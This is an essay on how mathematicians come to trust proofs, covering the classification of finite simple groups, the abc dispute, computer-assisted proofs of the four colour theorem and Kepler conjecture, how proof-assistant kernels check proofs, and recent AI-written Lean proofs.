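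De Millo and colleagues asked for objective evidence that verification worked at least as well as ordinary testing, and in 1979 there was none. Maurer himself put the price of proving a two-page cheque-writing program correct at about $10,000, and admitted that this was not worth paying. The evidence came about thirty years later, when researchers at the University of Utah generated random C programs and looked for compilers that translated them wrongly. They found such errors in every compiler they tested except CompCert, whose developers had formally verified its middle stages. The researchers spent about six years of processor time trying to break those stages.

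A reader brought up this result in a comment on Lipton (2019), *A Polemical Overreach?*, a blog post in which Lipton looked back at the paper he had written with two others. An editor wanted to include the paper in a collection of classics, but a colleague had objected to its "polemical overreach". Lipton admitted to mixed feelings. He did not repeat the prediction that verification would fail, but he defended two narrower points. He argued that proofs should explain as well as certify, and he asked, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" A proof can show only that a program meets its specification, which may not be what its users wanted. Maurer had accepted this in 1979. Another correspondent that year cited a survey of data-processing departments in which emergency fixes and routine debugging took only 17% of the time spent on maintaining and enhancing programs. Much more time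 went on changes that users had requested, which a proof of correctness would not have prevented.

The prediction that no community could develop has also proved wrong. Lean FRO, the non-profit behind the proof assistant Lean, reports that its users' discussion forum passed 10,000 members in 2024 and that the shared library had received more than 20,000 contributions by January 2025. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians value being able to work with people they have never met. One person plans a formal proof and others fill in the missing parts. They mostly discuss definitions, statements and strategies, and seldom read the finished derivation step by step. So premise 3 was right that nobody would read the derivations, but it did not follow that a community would have nothing to share. De Millo and colleagues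 came close to seeing this, since they recommended general, reusable components that many people would have reason to examine.

If AI can routinely prove software correct, cost will no longer be much of a reason to leave ordinary software unverified. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI translated a widely used compression library into Lean and proved the new version correct. He leads Lean's development, so he has a stake in this claim.

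### The classification of finite simple groups

The claim about how mathematicians come to believe theorems (premise 2) has held up better than the prediction about software. One way to test the claim is to look at a theorem that people accepted before its proof was complete.

A group is, roughly, a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as the primes are for the whole numbers. By the classification theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of a few known infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Asperti and colleagues estimate that the theorem's proof fills more than 10,000 pages in 500 journal articles by about a hundred authors.

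Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work on classifying the finite simple groups, announced in the early 1980s that it was finished, but one part was missing. The proof needed a separate treatment of the quasithin groups, which are too small, in a technical sense, for the main methods. Geoffrey Mason had written about 800 pages on these groups but had neither finished nor published the manuscript. Specialists gradually became aware of the gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith spent seven years closing it, and in 2004 they published a new treatment of about 1,200 pages.

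Meanwhile mathematicians went on using the classification, though careful authors said when a result depended on it. Aschbacher recalled that in the 1990s he often called it a theorem while knowing that, formally, it was not one. This is strong evidence that mathematicians can believe a result before it has been proved. They had reasons for their confidence, including a long search that had found no new simple groups and the judgement of specialists who expected the quasithin case to work out as planned. The specialists were right, but nobody could have known that from the published proof.

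The same episode supports Lamport. The gap remained despite widespread acceptance, and the specialists knew it. They could say exactly what was missing because they were comparing what people had written with what a complete proof would have to contain. In 2008, Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon published an argument to fill another, much smaller omission that they had noticed.

The classification also weakens the contrast between theorems and verifications. Its proof is long, much of it is technical, and probably nobody has read all of it. If length and tedium made a derivation untrustworthy, mathematicians should not have trusted this one either. It differs from a verification in that specialists read many of its pieces closely and understood how they fitted together. That knowledge is fragile because many of those specialists have retired or died. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon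 began writing a more unified second proof partly so that younger mathematicians could still learn it.

### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

Mathematicians believed the classification of finite simple groups before its proof was complete. By contrast, most specialists do not believe Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture, even though it has been published.

The conjecture, which Joseph Oesterlé and David Masser proposed in 1985, concerns whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. It compares *c* with *r*, the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. Usually *r* is larger. But in 3 + 125 = 128, only the primes 2, 3 and 5 divide the numbers, so *r* is 30, and *c* is larger than even 30 to the power 1.4. The conjecture says that such exceptions are rare: for any fixed power greater than 1, *c* exceeds that power of *r* in only finitely many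 cases. Many other results in number theory would follow from it.

Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, posted four papers in 2012 that claimed to prove the conjecture. They ran to more than 500 pages and relied on his own theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which few people managed to learn. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German specialists in neighbouring fields, spent most of a week with him in Kyoto. They left convinced that the proof fails at Corollary 3.12, where the argument compares measurements made in several copies of the same mathematical structure. Scholze and Stix concluded that if the copies are matched consistently, the resulting inequality gives no useful information. Mochizuki replied that they had identified copies which his theory has to keep apart.

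Neither side persuaded the other, and in 2021 a journal of Mochizuki's own institute published the papers. He was the journal's chief editor but took no part in the decision. Publication seems to have changed few minds outside the small group that already accepted the proof. Mochizuki (2025), *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, still responds to what he regards as misunderstandings of his theory and contrasts social and political dynamics with mathematical truth.

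De Millo and colleagues would have expected publication to achieve little here. Referees approved the papers, but few people then retold the argument in their own words or used it to prove something else. This does not show that the proof is wrong. A social process works poorly when only a handful of people know a theory well enough to judge it, because they may all have learned it from its author. Outsiders must then either spend years learning the theory or decide whom to trust.

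Lipton doubted in 2019 that a machine check would settle the matter, and thought that a proof that explained more or led to other results had a better chance. Mochizuki's *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), a progress report on translating the theory into Lean, treats formalisation as a means of communication as well as verification. Its "skeletal" code for the step leading to Corollary 3.12 lays out the argument without proving all of it, so it does not answer Scholze and Stix. Lean FRO's list of milestones for 2026 includes the March announcement of a project called LANA, but up to September it records no checked proof of the abc conjecture from LANA or anyone else.

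Lipton was probably too pessimistic about what a complete formal proof would achieve. The abc conjecture can be stated briefly in elementary terms, so specialists could readily agree that a formal statement of it was correct. If Lean then accepted a proof that assumed only the usual axioms, it would be very hard to keep doubting the conjecture, though number theorists might still ignore the theory behind the proof. A failed attempt at formalisation would settle much less, because Mochizuki's supporters could blame the translation into Lean.

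### The argument in 2026

AI systems have now produced machine-checked proofs of new results before any mathematician has understood them. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), by the 1979 article's two surviving authors, responds to OpenAI's release of 722 machine-written manuscripts, 162 of which Lean had checked. DeMillo and Lipton argue that a checked proof in an online repository does not oblige mathematicians to read it. Reading takes time they could spend on something else, so anyone who wants them to read a proof has to show that the result deserves it.

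This seems right. The 1979 article quoted an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, most of which everybody else ignores, and a machine check doesn't make a theorem more interesting. But DeMillo and Lipton also hold that a proof nobody can read does not function as a proof, and that knowing one exists is useless. This is much less convincing, because a mathematician who knows that a conjecture is true can stop looking for counterexamples and can rely on every result that others have derived from it. Just knowing that the abc conjecture is true, for example, would be very useful.

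They also extend the old objection about specifications to mathematics. Euler's formula for solids with flat faces is *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. It holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2), but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0 and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids the formula applies to. A system that formalises an open problem could make a similar mistake in its definitions and prove the wrong theorem.

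The danger is real, but DeMillo and Lipton overstate it. In 1979 they argued that mathematics differs from software partly because important theorems are short and easy to state, and many still are. The author of a formal statement must also commit to a definition, so a critic can ask whether that definition includes the picture frame. DeMillo and Lipton's prediction that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems looks even weaker. According to Lean FRO's history, Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem two months before the prediction appeared. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* says that its AI system Claude wrote the proof largely on its own in 11 days.

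DeMillo and Lipton propose a test for a company that thinks its system has solved an important problem. The company would submit one result to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone to explain it, defend the definitions and answer questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so the company could easily get a hearing. The test would show whether anybody at the company understands the result, but it would be a poor way to find errors. Katz, for example, missed the gap in Wiles's proof when he heard the argument in lectures.

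Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, gives the machine check more credit. He distinguishes a certificate, which can make a statement certain without showing anyone why it holds, from a demonstration, which does not happen until somebody understands it. His example is OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, which came with 616,000 lines of Lean. Gamburd does not object to certificates themselves, but he worries that a result no one in the field understands will one day appear in a journal, win a prize and become the basis for other mathematicians' work. He calls the decision to accept something as mathematics "the sovereign act", and he urges mathematicians to withhold acceptance from companies that ignore their practices.

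Mathematicians rely all the time on theorems they have not checked, which is an obvious objection to Gamburd's argument. He answers that they could check them if they had to, much as the holder of a promissory note can demand payment, whereas nobody can follow a proof too complex for any human. The difference is real, but he concedes that people could presumably still read the Navier–Stokes proof, so his worst case had not yet arrived. His comparison of a checker's verdict to a sovereign declaring a miracle also makes the verdict sound too much like a decree. Anyone with a computer can run the check again, and other people can write a second checker, but a sovereign's subjects have no such way to test a declared miracle.

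Writers agree more about what happens to a result after it passes. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) suggests that journals could use AI tools to filter submissions, but holds that passing a filter cannot replace acceptance by the mathematical community, which is slow and depends on people. In the slowest stage, it says, mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, find a better proof, connect the result with neighbouring ones and absorb it into the tools that everyone uses. De Millo and colleagues described a very similar process in the 1970s.

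Maryna Viazovska's solution of the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions shows how quickly mathematicians can accept a proof when the argument is clear. Lipton used it in 2019 as an example of a proof that needed no machine check. Several people understood it within days, and within a week she and four colleagues had adapted it to 24 dimensions. Mathematicians have since had it checked by machine anyway. According to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*, a team spent more than a year translating the argument into Lean before an AI system helped to finish the eight-dimensional case in five days. By then mathematicians had long accepted the proof, and few people felt they needed the added assurance.

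For a machine-written proof the order is reversed. The certificate comes first, and it may be all there is for some time. Withholding acceptance can keep such a result out of journals and deny it a prize, but it cannot stop other provers from using it, because a formal proof can import any checked theorem whether or not a person has understood it. Lean FRO's history already lists one library, Tau Ceti, in which AI systems write the mathematics and other AI systems review it, while people decide what the library should cover.

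## Proofs that rely on long computer calculations

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, announced a proof of the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Nobody could read the proof in full, because part of it was a calculation that had taken 1,200 hours on three computers. By contrast, people wrote the 10,000 pages of the classification of finite simple groups, and specialists read many of them closely. Appel and Haken took their plan from Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof, which stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

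### Kempe's plan and its flaw

Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with the fewest countries. Four colours are then enough for every map with fewer countries. He could also assume that exactly three countries meet at each corner. Every corner then joins three borders and every border has two ends, so 3*V* = 2*E*. Putting this into Euler's formula, *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, gives an average of 6 − 12/*F* neighbours per country. Since that is less than six, some country has at most five neighbours.

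Kempe tried to show that the smallest map needing five colours could not contain a country with five or fewer neighbours. If the country had three neighbours, he could merge it into one of them, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back. Its neighbours would use at most three colours, so one would be free.

The four neighbours around a country might use all four colours, say red, blue, green and yellow in that order. The red neighbour belongs to a chain of connected countries coloured red or green. If this chain does not reach the green neighbour, swapping red and green throughout it frees red for the country in the middle. If it does, the chain separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow on one side of the chain frees a colour.

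Kempe's proof relied on two colour swaps for a country with five neighbours. Heawood showed in 1890 that making one swap can disrupt the chain of countries needed for the other. He kept enough of the argument to prove that five colours are always enough, but repairing the proof for four colours took until 1976.

### What the computer did in 1976

The repair used larger groups of countries, called configurations, in place of the single country with five neighbours. Appel and Haken needed a list of configurations that was *unavoidable*, meaning that every map contains at least one configuration from it. Each configuration also had to be *reducible*, meaning that the smallest map needing five colours cannot contain it. If such a list exists, there can be no smallest map needing five colours, and therefore no map that needs five colours.

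Testing reducibility is routine but laborious. In 1913 George Birkhoff studied a group of four countries, each with five neighbours, surrounded by a ring of six others. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) explains that the ring has 31 essentially different colourings. Sixteen extend directly to the four countries inside, and colour swaps turn the other fifteen into colourings that do. Appel and Haken needed rings of 14 countries, and a ring of that size has 199,291 colourings. They estimated that checking the computer's output for one difficult configuration would take a person about five years of full-time work.

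Mathematicians show that a list is unavoidable by a method called discharging. They give each country with *k* neighbours a charge of 6 − *k*. By Euler's formula, the charges on any map add up to 12. Moving charge between countries does not change the total, so some country must end up with a positive charge. The configurations that can surround such a country form an unavoidable list.

If every country in a map has at least five neighbours, then some country with five neighbours touches one with five or six. The proof assigns each country a charge of six minus its number of neighbours, and these charges total 12. Each country with five neighbours then gives a fifth of a unit to every neighbour that has seven or more. Suppose no country with five neighbours touches one with five or six. Then every country with five neighbours gives away its whole charge. A country with seven neighbours starts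 at −1 and could become positive only if at least six of those neighbours had five neighbours themselves, but then two of the six would touch. Countries with eight or more neighbours start too low to become positive. So no country ends with a positive charge, which is a contradiction because the transfers leave the total at 12.

Appel and Haken's final procedure had 487 discharging rules. They first used a program for the discharging, but switched to working by hand because that made the rules easier to change. *The Solution of the Four-Color-Map Problem* (Scientific American, 1977) reports that they analysed about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand, while the computer tested more than 2,000 configurations. The final proof used 1,482 of these configurations.

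### Checking the hand work and the computer work

Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month checking the 700 pages of hand analysis and found about 800 mistakes. Most were typing errors, and she corrected all but 50 herself. The other 50 took five days to repair. Haken found this reassuring, because he and Appel could easily replace a configuration that turned out not to be reducible. That is a good reason to believe the theorem, though it does not guarantee that the printed proof is correct.

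The authors helped to choose their referees. According to Wilson, Appel spent much of a sabbatical in France going through the discharging argument step by step with Jean Mayer. Frank Allaire refereed the reducibility part. He had been close to finishing his own proof and had better methods for testing configurations, so he was unusually well qualified and unlikely to be lenient. The referees checked the calculations by running an independent program instead of trying to read through them.

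Many mathematicians remained uneasy, for different reasons. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) repeats Appel's recollection that, at an early talk about the proof, listeners over forty could not believe that a computer's proof was correct, while those under forty could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculation were correct.

The younger listeners seem to have had more reason to worry. In the 1980s Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Germany, set out to check the discharging part, which people were supposed to be able to check by hand, for his master's thesis. He got through about 40% of it in a year and found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to correct. In 1998 Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, still knew of no complete independent check of that part.

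### Did the computer bring experiment into mathematics?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the four colour theorem meant changing the idea of a proof. In outline, and following Secco and Pereira, his argument was:

1. A traditional proof convinces people, can in principle be put into formal logic, and is something a mathematician can survey.
2. Nobody can survey the four colour proof, because checking its calculations by hand would take longer than a lifetime.
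3. Mathematicians accept the calculations because they trust the computer, and this trust rests on empirical facts about machines.
4. The computer run is therefore a kind of experiment. Mathematicians know the theorem partly from experience, and they could be wrong about it in the way that scientists can be wrong.

Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. He argued that a computer using the same methods of proof as people produces a proof in the old sense, however hard it is to follow. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the calculations rest partly on experience but denied that this was new, because calculations people do by hand also rest partly on experience. Dag Prawitz later agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only partly by deduction, but thought a computer's report could deserve more trust than a person's.

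Teller seems right about the word "proof", but Detlefsen and Luker's reply is more useful to someone deciding whether to believe the theorem, who has to rely on the check. A referee who passes a lemma because its author has a good record is also relying on experience. If every check relies partly on experience, it makes more sense to ask how often each kind fails and whether a second check would catch the failure.

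Running the same program again is a poor second check because, as Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof*, it cannot reveal a programmer's mistake, the most common cause of "computer" error. A program written by someone else is a better check. Appel's 1984 standard was that readers should get the program and a way to confirm its inputs, so that anyone still worried could write their own checking program.

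### Two later proofs of the four colour theorem

Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to work through Appel and Haken's proof and gave up after a week. They were more worried about the analysis done by hand than about the use of a computer. They spent a year developing their own proof using the same approach and published it in 1997. It needed only 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules, and they used a computer for both parts of the proof.

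They wrote out the computer part of the discharging argument in about 13,000 lines of a formal language. A person could check any one line, but Thomas admitted that he and his colleagues did not have the persistence to check them all. Instead, two of his students each wrote a program to check one part of the calculation, and a student of Bojan Mohar's confirmed both parts with programs of his own.

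Thomas conceded that everyone had to take the compiler and the hardware on faith. He thought it far more likely that a person would make a mistake working through so many cases than that different machines would all make the same error. His argument is convincing about hardware but less convincing about a mistake in what the programs were meant to test, because people working from the same description could all repeat it.

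Georges Gonthier ran into this problem in 2000, when he used the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) to prove that part of the 1997 code was correct. He succeeded, but the result depended on his specification of what the code should do, and he could not be sure that the specification was right. He therefore formalised the whole proof, including the mathematics that people had previously checked by reading, and finished in 2005.

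In Gonthier's version, the program that tests reducibility comes with a proof that whenever it returns "true", the configuration is reducible. Coq can then run the program instead of storing a separate argument for each case. The largest configurations have about 20 million cases. The mathematical part of the proof uses the program's results, so if the program's specification had not matched what that part needed, the proof would have had a gap and Coq would have rejected it. A reader still has to confirm that the final theorem is about colouring maps, but its statement needs only basic notions from topology.

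### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal-sized balls is denser than the pyramid of oranges on a market stall, which fills π/√18, or about 74%, of the space. Viazovska solved the eight-dimensional version of this problem. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson completed a proof of Kepler's claim in 1998, and Hales submitted about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data to the *Annals of Mathematics*.

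Like the four colour proof, it reduced an infinite problem to a finite list of cases. If a denser packing existed, it would contain a cluster of balls with unusual properties. A computer listed the possible patterns for such a cluster, and further calculations showed that none could occur.

Those calculations often replaced a difficult condition with a weaker one that was easier to refute. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example. Suppose *x* + *x*² ≤ 3 and *x* ≥ 2. We can replace *x*² with a new variable *y* and keep only the fact that *y* ≥ 4. Then *x* + *y* is at least 6, which contradicts *x* + *y* ≤ 3. In the real proof, the computer did this with large systems of inequalities.

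The proof also needed nearly a thousand inequalities that hold over whole ranges of values. To prove one, a program calculates with upper and lower bounds. For example, suppose the claim is that *x* − arctan *x* is positive for every *x* from 1 to 2. Subtracting the largest value of arctan *x* from the smallest value of *x* gives a lower bound of about −0.11, which is too low to prove the claim. Splitting the range at 1.5 gives lower bounds of about 0.02 and 0.39 for the two halves, which proves it. Hales's inequalities had up to six variables, so some ranges had to be split into very many pieces.

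The *Annals* appointed a panel of twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, who worked on the proof for about four years. They could assess its strategy and test particular claims. In an account quoted by Hales and colleagues, Jeffrey Lagarias says the referees found every claim they checked in detail to be "essentially correct". In 2003 the panel reported that it was 99% certain of the proof but could not certify the calculations and had no energy left to continue.

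The 99% figure was the panel's judgement, since nobody had a record of similar proofs from which to calculate an error rate. Checking many claims gives good evidence that an author works carefully, but a proof by cases fails if even one case is wrong, including one that nobody checked. The *Annals* published a 121-page account in 2005, and *Discrete and Computational Geometry* published the full proof in 2006, though it had still not been fully certified.

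The referees were right about the theorem, but even the part of the proof that people could read contained an error. It was in the "main estimate", the most technically difficult part of the text, and *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) described and corrected it.

### Flyspeck

Hales had announced in January 2003 that he would produce a formal proof. He called the project Flyspeck, a word that contains the initials of "formal proof of Kepler". It became a large international collaboration after a conference in Hanoi in 2009 and was finished in 2014. The official account has 22 authors.

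The team rewrote the mathematics as they formalised it, so they do not claim to have verified the 1998 proof. They corrected hundreds of small errors and found a bug in the original program for listing patterns. The bug had not affected the 1998 result, but it caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two cases.

| Part of the formal proof | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Main argument | The text of the proof | About 5 hours |
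| List of possible patterns | 18,762 patterns, from about 2 billion candidates | A few hours |
| Systems of simplified inequalities | 43,078 systems | About 15 hours |
| Inequalities over ranges | More than 23,000 pieces | About 5,000 processor-hours |

The inequalities over ranges took so long because the proof assistant HOL Light derived every arithmetic result as a theorem instead of using the computer's built-in arithmetic for fractions. The job took less than a week with 32 processor cores running in parallel. A second run at Radboud University used about 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results. This rules out most hardware faults, but a bug in HOL Light could have affected both runs, so the team also replayed the recorded proof of the main argument in another proof assistant, HOL Zero.

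*A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* set the goal of a complete proof inside one proof assistant. Flyspeck did not meet this goal, because the team listed the patterns in Isabelle and did everything else in HOL Light. They translated one statement between the two systems by hand, and Hales and colleagues considered that translation the most likely place for an error.

Mark Adams, one of the team, described how an outsider should audit the result. The auditor reruns the proof, checks that the definitions match their usual mathematical meanings, looks for extra axioms, and inspects the proof assistant, assuming throughout that the authors might be trying to cheat. Most of this work requires someone trained in proof assistants, with very little need for an expert on sphere packing.

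The twelve referees could judge Hales's strategy, but there was too much calculation for them to certify. Flyspeck used HOL Light and Isabelle to check the calculation, so believing the result now means trusting those programs. Hales and colleagues call a formal proof in HOL Light more reliable "by orders of magnitude" than a refereed one. Nobody has measured either error rate well enough to confirm this, but the part of HOL Light that has to be right is only a few hundred lines long, and other people have examined it closely.

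## How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant such as HOL Light or Lean is usually a large program with an editor, a library and many tools for finding proofs, but only a small part of it, the *kernel*, decides whether a proof is correct. A mistake in another tool may waste an author's time, but it should not make the kernel accept an invalid proof.

### From script to proof object

An author starts with a formal statement. This one, in Lean, means "if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true", and a proof follows it:

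```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  exact And.right h
  exact And.left h
```

The last four lines are the proof script. Each is a *tactic*, an instruction for building part of the proof. The first assumes A ∧ B and names the assumption *h*. The second splits the goal, B ∧ A, into two goals, B and A, which the last two lines prove. Lean's tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, compares tactics to the advice a mathematician might give a reader, such as to unfold a definition and then apply the previous lemma. Some tactics search for a proof themselves. A person or an AI system can write the script.

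A program called the elaborator fills in what the author left out, such as whether a plus sign adds whole numbers or real numbers. The tactics and the elaborator turn the script into a *proof object*, which is a complete proof in the kernel's much simpler language. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, explains that nobody needs to trust a tactic, however complicated, because its output still has to pass the kernel. The proof object is a witness, like the factors 83 and 97 of 8,051, so it doesn't matter how anyone found it.

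### Checking the example

The proof object for the example fits on one line:

```
fun h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

Lean treats a proof of "X implies Y" as a function that turns any proof of X into a proof of Y. Checking a proof is then the same job as checking that a program never gives a function the wrong type of data, such as text where it needs a number. (Logicians call this the Curry–Howard correspondence.) The function here is much like one that swaps the two elements of a pair. The kernel works out what each part proves, starting from the inside:

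| Part of the proof object | Rule | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| `h` | An assumption proves what the author assumed | A ∧ B |
| `And.right h` | From a proof of X ∧ Y, get a proof of Y | B |
| `And.left h` | From a proof of X ∧ Y, get a proof of X | A |
| `And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)` | From proofs of X and of Y, get a proof of X ∧ Y | B ∧ A |
| `fun h => ...` | If assuming X gives a proof of Y, then X implies Y | A ∧ B → B ∧ A |

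Finally, the kernel compares the last entry with the theorem as stated. They match, so it accepts the proof.

Suppose the author had written `And.right (And.left h)`. `And.right` needs a proof of an "and" statement, but `And.left h` proves only A, so the kernel would stop there with an error. A subtler mistake would be putting the two halves in the wrong order, as in `And.intro (And.left h) (And.right h)`. Every step then follows a rule, but the result proves that A ∧ B implies A ∧ B, so the final comparison fails and the kernel rejects the proof. Lean would normally report either mistake earlier, during elaboration, but the kernel's check does not depend on that. A rejection shows only that this object does not prove the theorem, which may still be true.

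The kernel checks long proofs the same way. Its language has just ten kinds of expression, and when a proof cites an earlier theorem, the kernel looks up the theorem's statement without rechecking its proof.

The kernel sometimes also has to calculate. To accept that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same number, it evaluates both sides. Lean's kernel can use ordinary computer arithmetic for whole numbers. This is much faster than deriving every sum as a theorem, as HOL Light did for Flyspeck, but it means people have to trust the arithmetic software too. A valid proof can still be impossible to check in practice. Pollack (1997) gives an example with the Ackermann function, whose values grow enormously fast. A checker can't finish checking a proof that ack(100) − ack(100) = 0 if it has to compute ack(100), but it can easily check a proof that first shows *n* − *n* = 0 for every *n*.

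### Two ways to keep the trusted part small

Lean and Rocq store the proof object so that another program can check it later. This design follows the *de Bruijn criterion*, named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began the Automath proof checker in the late 1960s. Rocq's manual describes the criterion as keeping a small, clearly separated trusted part inside a much more complex system. Lean can export its proof objects to a file, and a separately written checker can check them without using any of Lean's own software. One such checker, nanoda, is written in Rust. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents another, written in Lean itself, which can check all of Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and takes 20–50% longer than the official kernel.

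HOL Light uses a design from LCF, a system that Robin Milner's group developed in the 1970s. In an LCF system, "theorem" is a type of data, and only a few trusted functions can create data of that type. Proving the swap example in a simple system of this kind might take five function calls:

1. Assume A ∧ B. The function returns the theorem "assuming A ∧ B, A ∧ B".
2. Take the right half, which gives "assuming A ∧ B, B".
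3. Take the left half of the first theorem, which gives "assuming A ∧ B, A".
4. Combine the last two into "assuming A ∧ B, B ∧ A".
5. Turn the assumption into a condition, which gives "A ∧ B implies B ∧ A".

Calling the second function on a theorem that is not an "and" statement produces an error instead of a theorem. People can write any search program around these functions, but the design relies on the programming language, which prevents that program from creating a theorem in any other way.

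An LCF system can throw away each step once it has produced the theorem, which saves a lot of memory. But a sceptic has to rerun the script or get someone to record the steps, as the Flyspeck team did when they replayed their main argument in HOL Zero. A stored proof object makes a second check easier, though people may not bother to do one. Mathematics and Computation (2016), a blog, pointed out that Coq users downloaded each other's scripts and reran them instead of checking the stored proofs. Rerunning a script depends on the complicated software for finding proofs. External checkers for Lean have since made it easier to check stored proofs directly.

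Either way, the kernel is tiny compared with what it checks. HOL Light's kernel has fewer than 500 lines, according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*, so a person can check it by hand. Lean's kernel is larger, with several thousand lines of C++. *Type Checking in Lean 4* says that writing another one is "not an afternoon project" but is realistic for an enthusiastic amateur. Mathlib has well over a million lines, and Lean FRO records a single proof from July 2026, 1.2 million lines long, that disproves a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points.

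The size of the trusted code was once an obstacle. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) repeats a remark by J Moore, who helped write NQTHM, an early prover. Moore said that for years the program was longer than all the proofs it had checked put together, so anyone who wanted to believe those proofs would have done better to read them all.

### Moving trust to the checker and the statement

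Pollack imagines receiving computer files that supposedly contain a formal proof of Fermat's last theorem but are far too long to read. He divides the problem of whether to believe the proof into two questions.

The first question is "Is it a theorem?", meaning whether the files contain a valid derivation. A machine can answer this, and Pollack advises using a checker simple enough to read and understand. Someone who understands why the checker accepts only valid derivations has a reason to believe any derivation it accepts.

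The second question is "What theorem is it?" No machine can answer this, because answering it means comparing a formal statement with an idea in somebody's head. The reader has to examine the statement, every definition it depends on and any extra assumptions, but can skip the lemmas. This is easy for Fermat's last theorem, because the formal statement is almost the same as the usual one.

A reader who relies on a refereed paper trusts that its author was careful and that a referee looked in the right places. With a formal proof, Pollack argued, the reader instead trusts the checker and their own understanding of the statement. He was answering De Millo, Lipton and Perlis. He agreed with them that belief in a theorem grows through social processes, but denied that people must take a machine-checked proof on faith. Different people can run different checkers on the same proof, and a community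 can come to trust a few checkers that many people have examined.

Few people who use Lean have read its kernel, so most still rely on experts. A referee who spends ten hours on a paper helps with only that paper, whereas an expert who spends ten hours examining the kernel helps with every proof it will ever check. For the same reason, a mistake in the kernel could affect all of those proofs.

Pollack did not think he had solved the problem completely. Nobody can understand a whole computer the way they can understand a short program, so belief in a formal proof still depends partly on experience of how machines behave. He later remarked, in a mailing-list discussion with Makarius, Paulson and colleagues (2016), that truly independent checking is a lot to ask of a reader.

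### What formalization costs

A kernel will not fill gaps in a proof. Paulson (2023) observes in *When is a computer proof a proof?* that machines are generally much harder to convince than a knowledgeable mathematician, and that formal proofs suffer from too much detail rather than gaps. The mathematicians in Weber's study disagreed about whether a student could leave out a fact about prime numbers. In Lean, the student would have to cite that fact or use a tactic that could find it. This removes the argument over how much a proof may leave out, but someone has to supply every detail.

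*Principia Mathematica* was the first sustained attempt to do this for mathematics. Harrison (2015), in *Formalization of Mathematics for Fun and Profit*, calls the work difficult and painstaking and thinks very few people have studied it in detail.

One measure of the burden is the *de Bruijn factor*, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary one. It varies widely between subjects. A reader commenting on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported factors of around 1,000 for some results about Turing machines, where the formal proof has to track several tapes at once. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has 616,000 lines of Lean and a 166-page paper, or about 3,700 lines of Lean per page. If a page has 45 lines, that is roughly 80 lines of Lean for each line of the paper, though some of the code may prove background facts the paper takes for granted.

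In 2005, Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took about one working week, or 40 hours. At that rate, a 20-page paper would take 800 hours even if it were no harder than a textbook, while Greiffenhagen's referees typically spent eight to ten hours on a paper. This difference helps explain why most mathematicians preferred referees.

AI systems can now do much of this work. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook assumes that a research article takes 20 times as much effort per page as a textbook. On that assumption, OpenAI's paper would have needed 132,800 hours of human work (166 × 40 × 20). OpenAI took 17 hours to verify the proof in Lean, so Cook concludes that the time required has fallen by four orders of magnitude.

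That is probably a large overestimate. The multiplier of 20 is a guess, and the 17 hours are elapsed time, which doesn't account for how many machines ran in parallel. A commenter on Cook's post put the computing bill at one or two million dollars, about the cost of 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. If that is right, the cost fell by a factor of about 13. Without Cook's multiplier, people would have needed only 6,640 hours, and the AI would have cost more.

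The gain in speed is much clearer, since 6,640 hours is more than three years of full-time work for one person. A project to formalize Fermat's last theorem began in December 2023, and Claude wrote a complete proof in 11 days in 2026. Such comparisons leave out the work people have put into building Mathlib since 2017, which AI systems benefit from.

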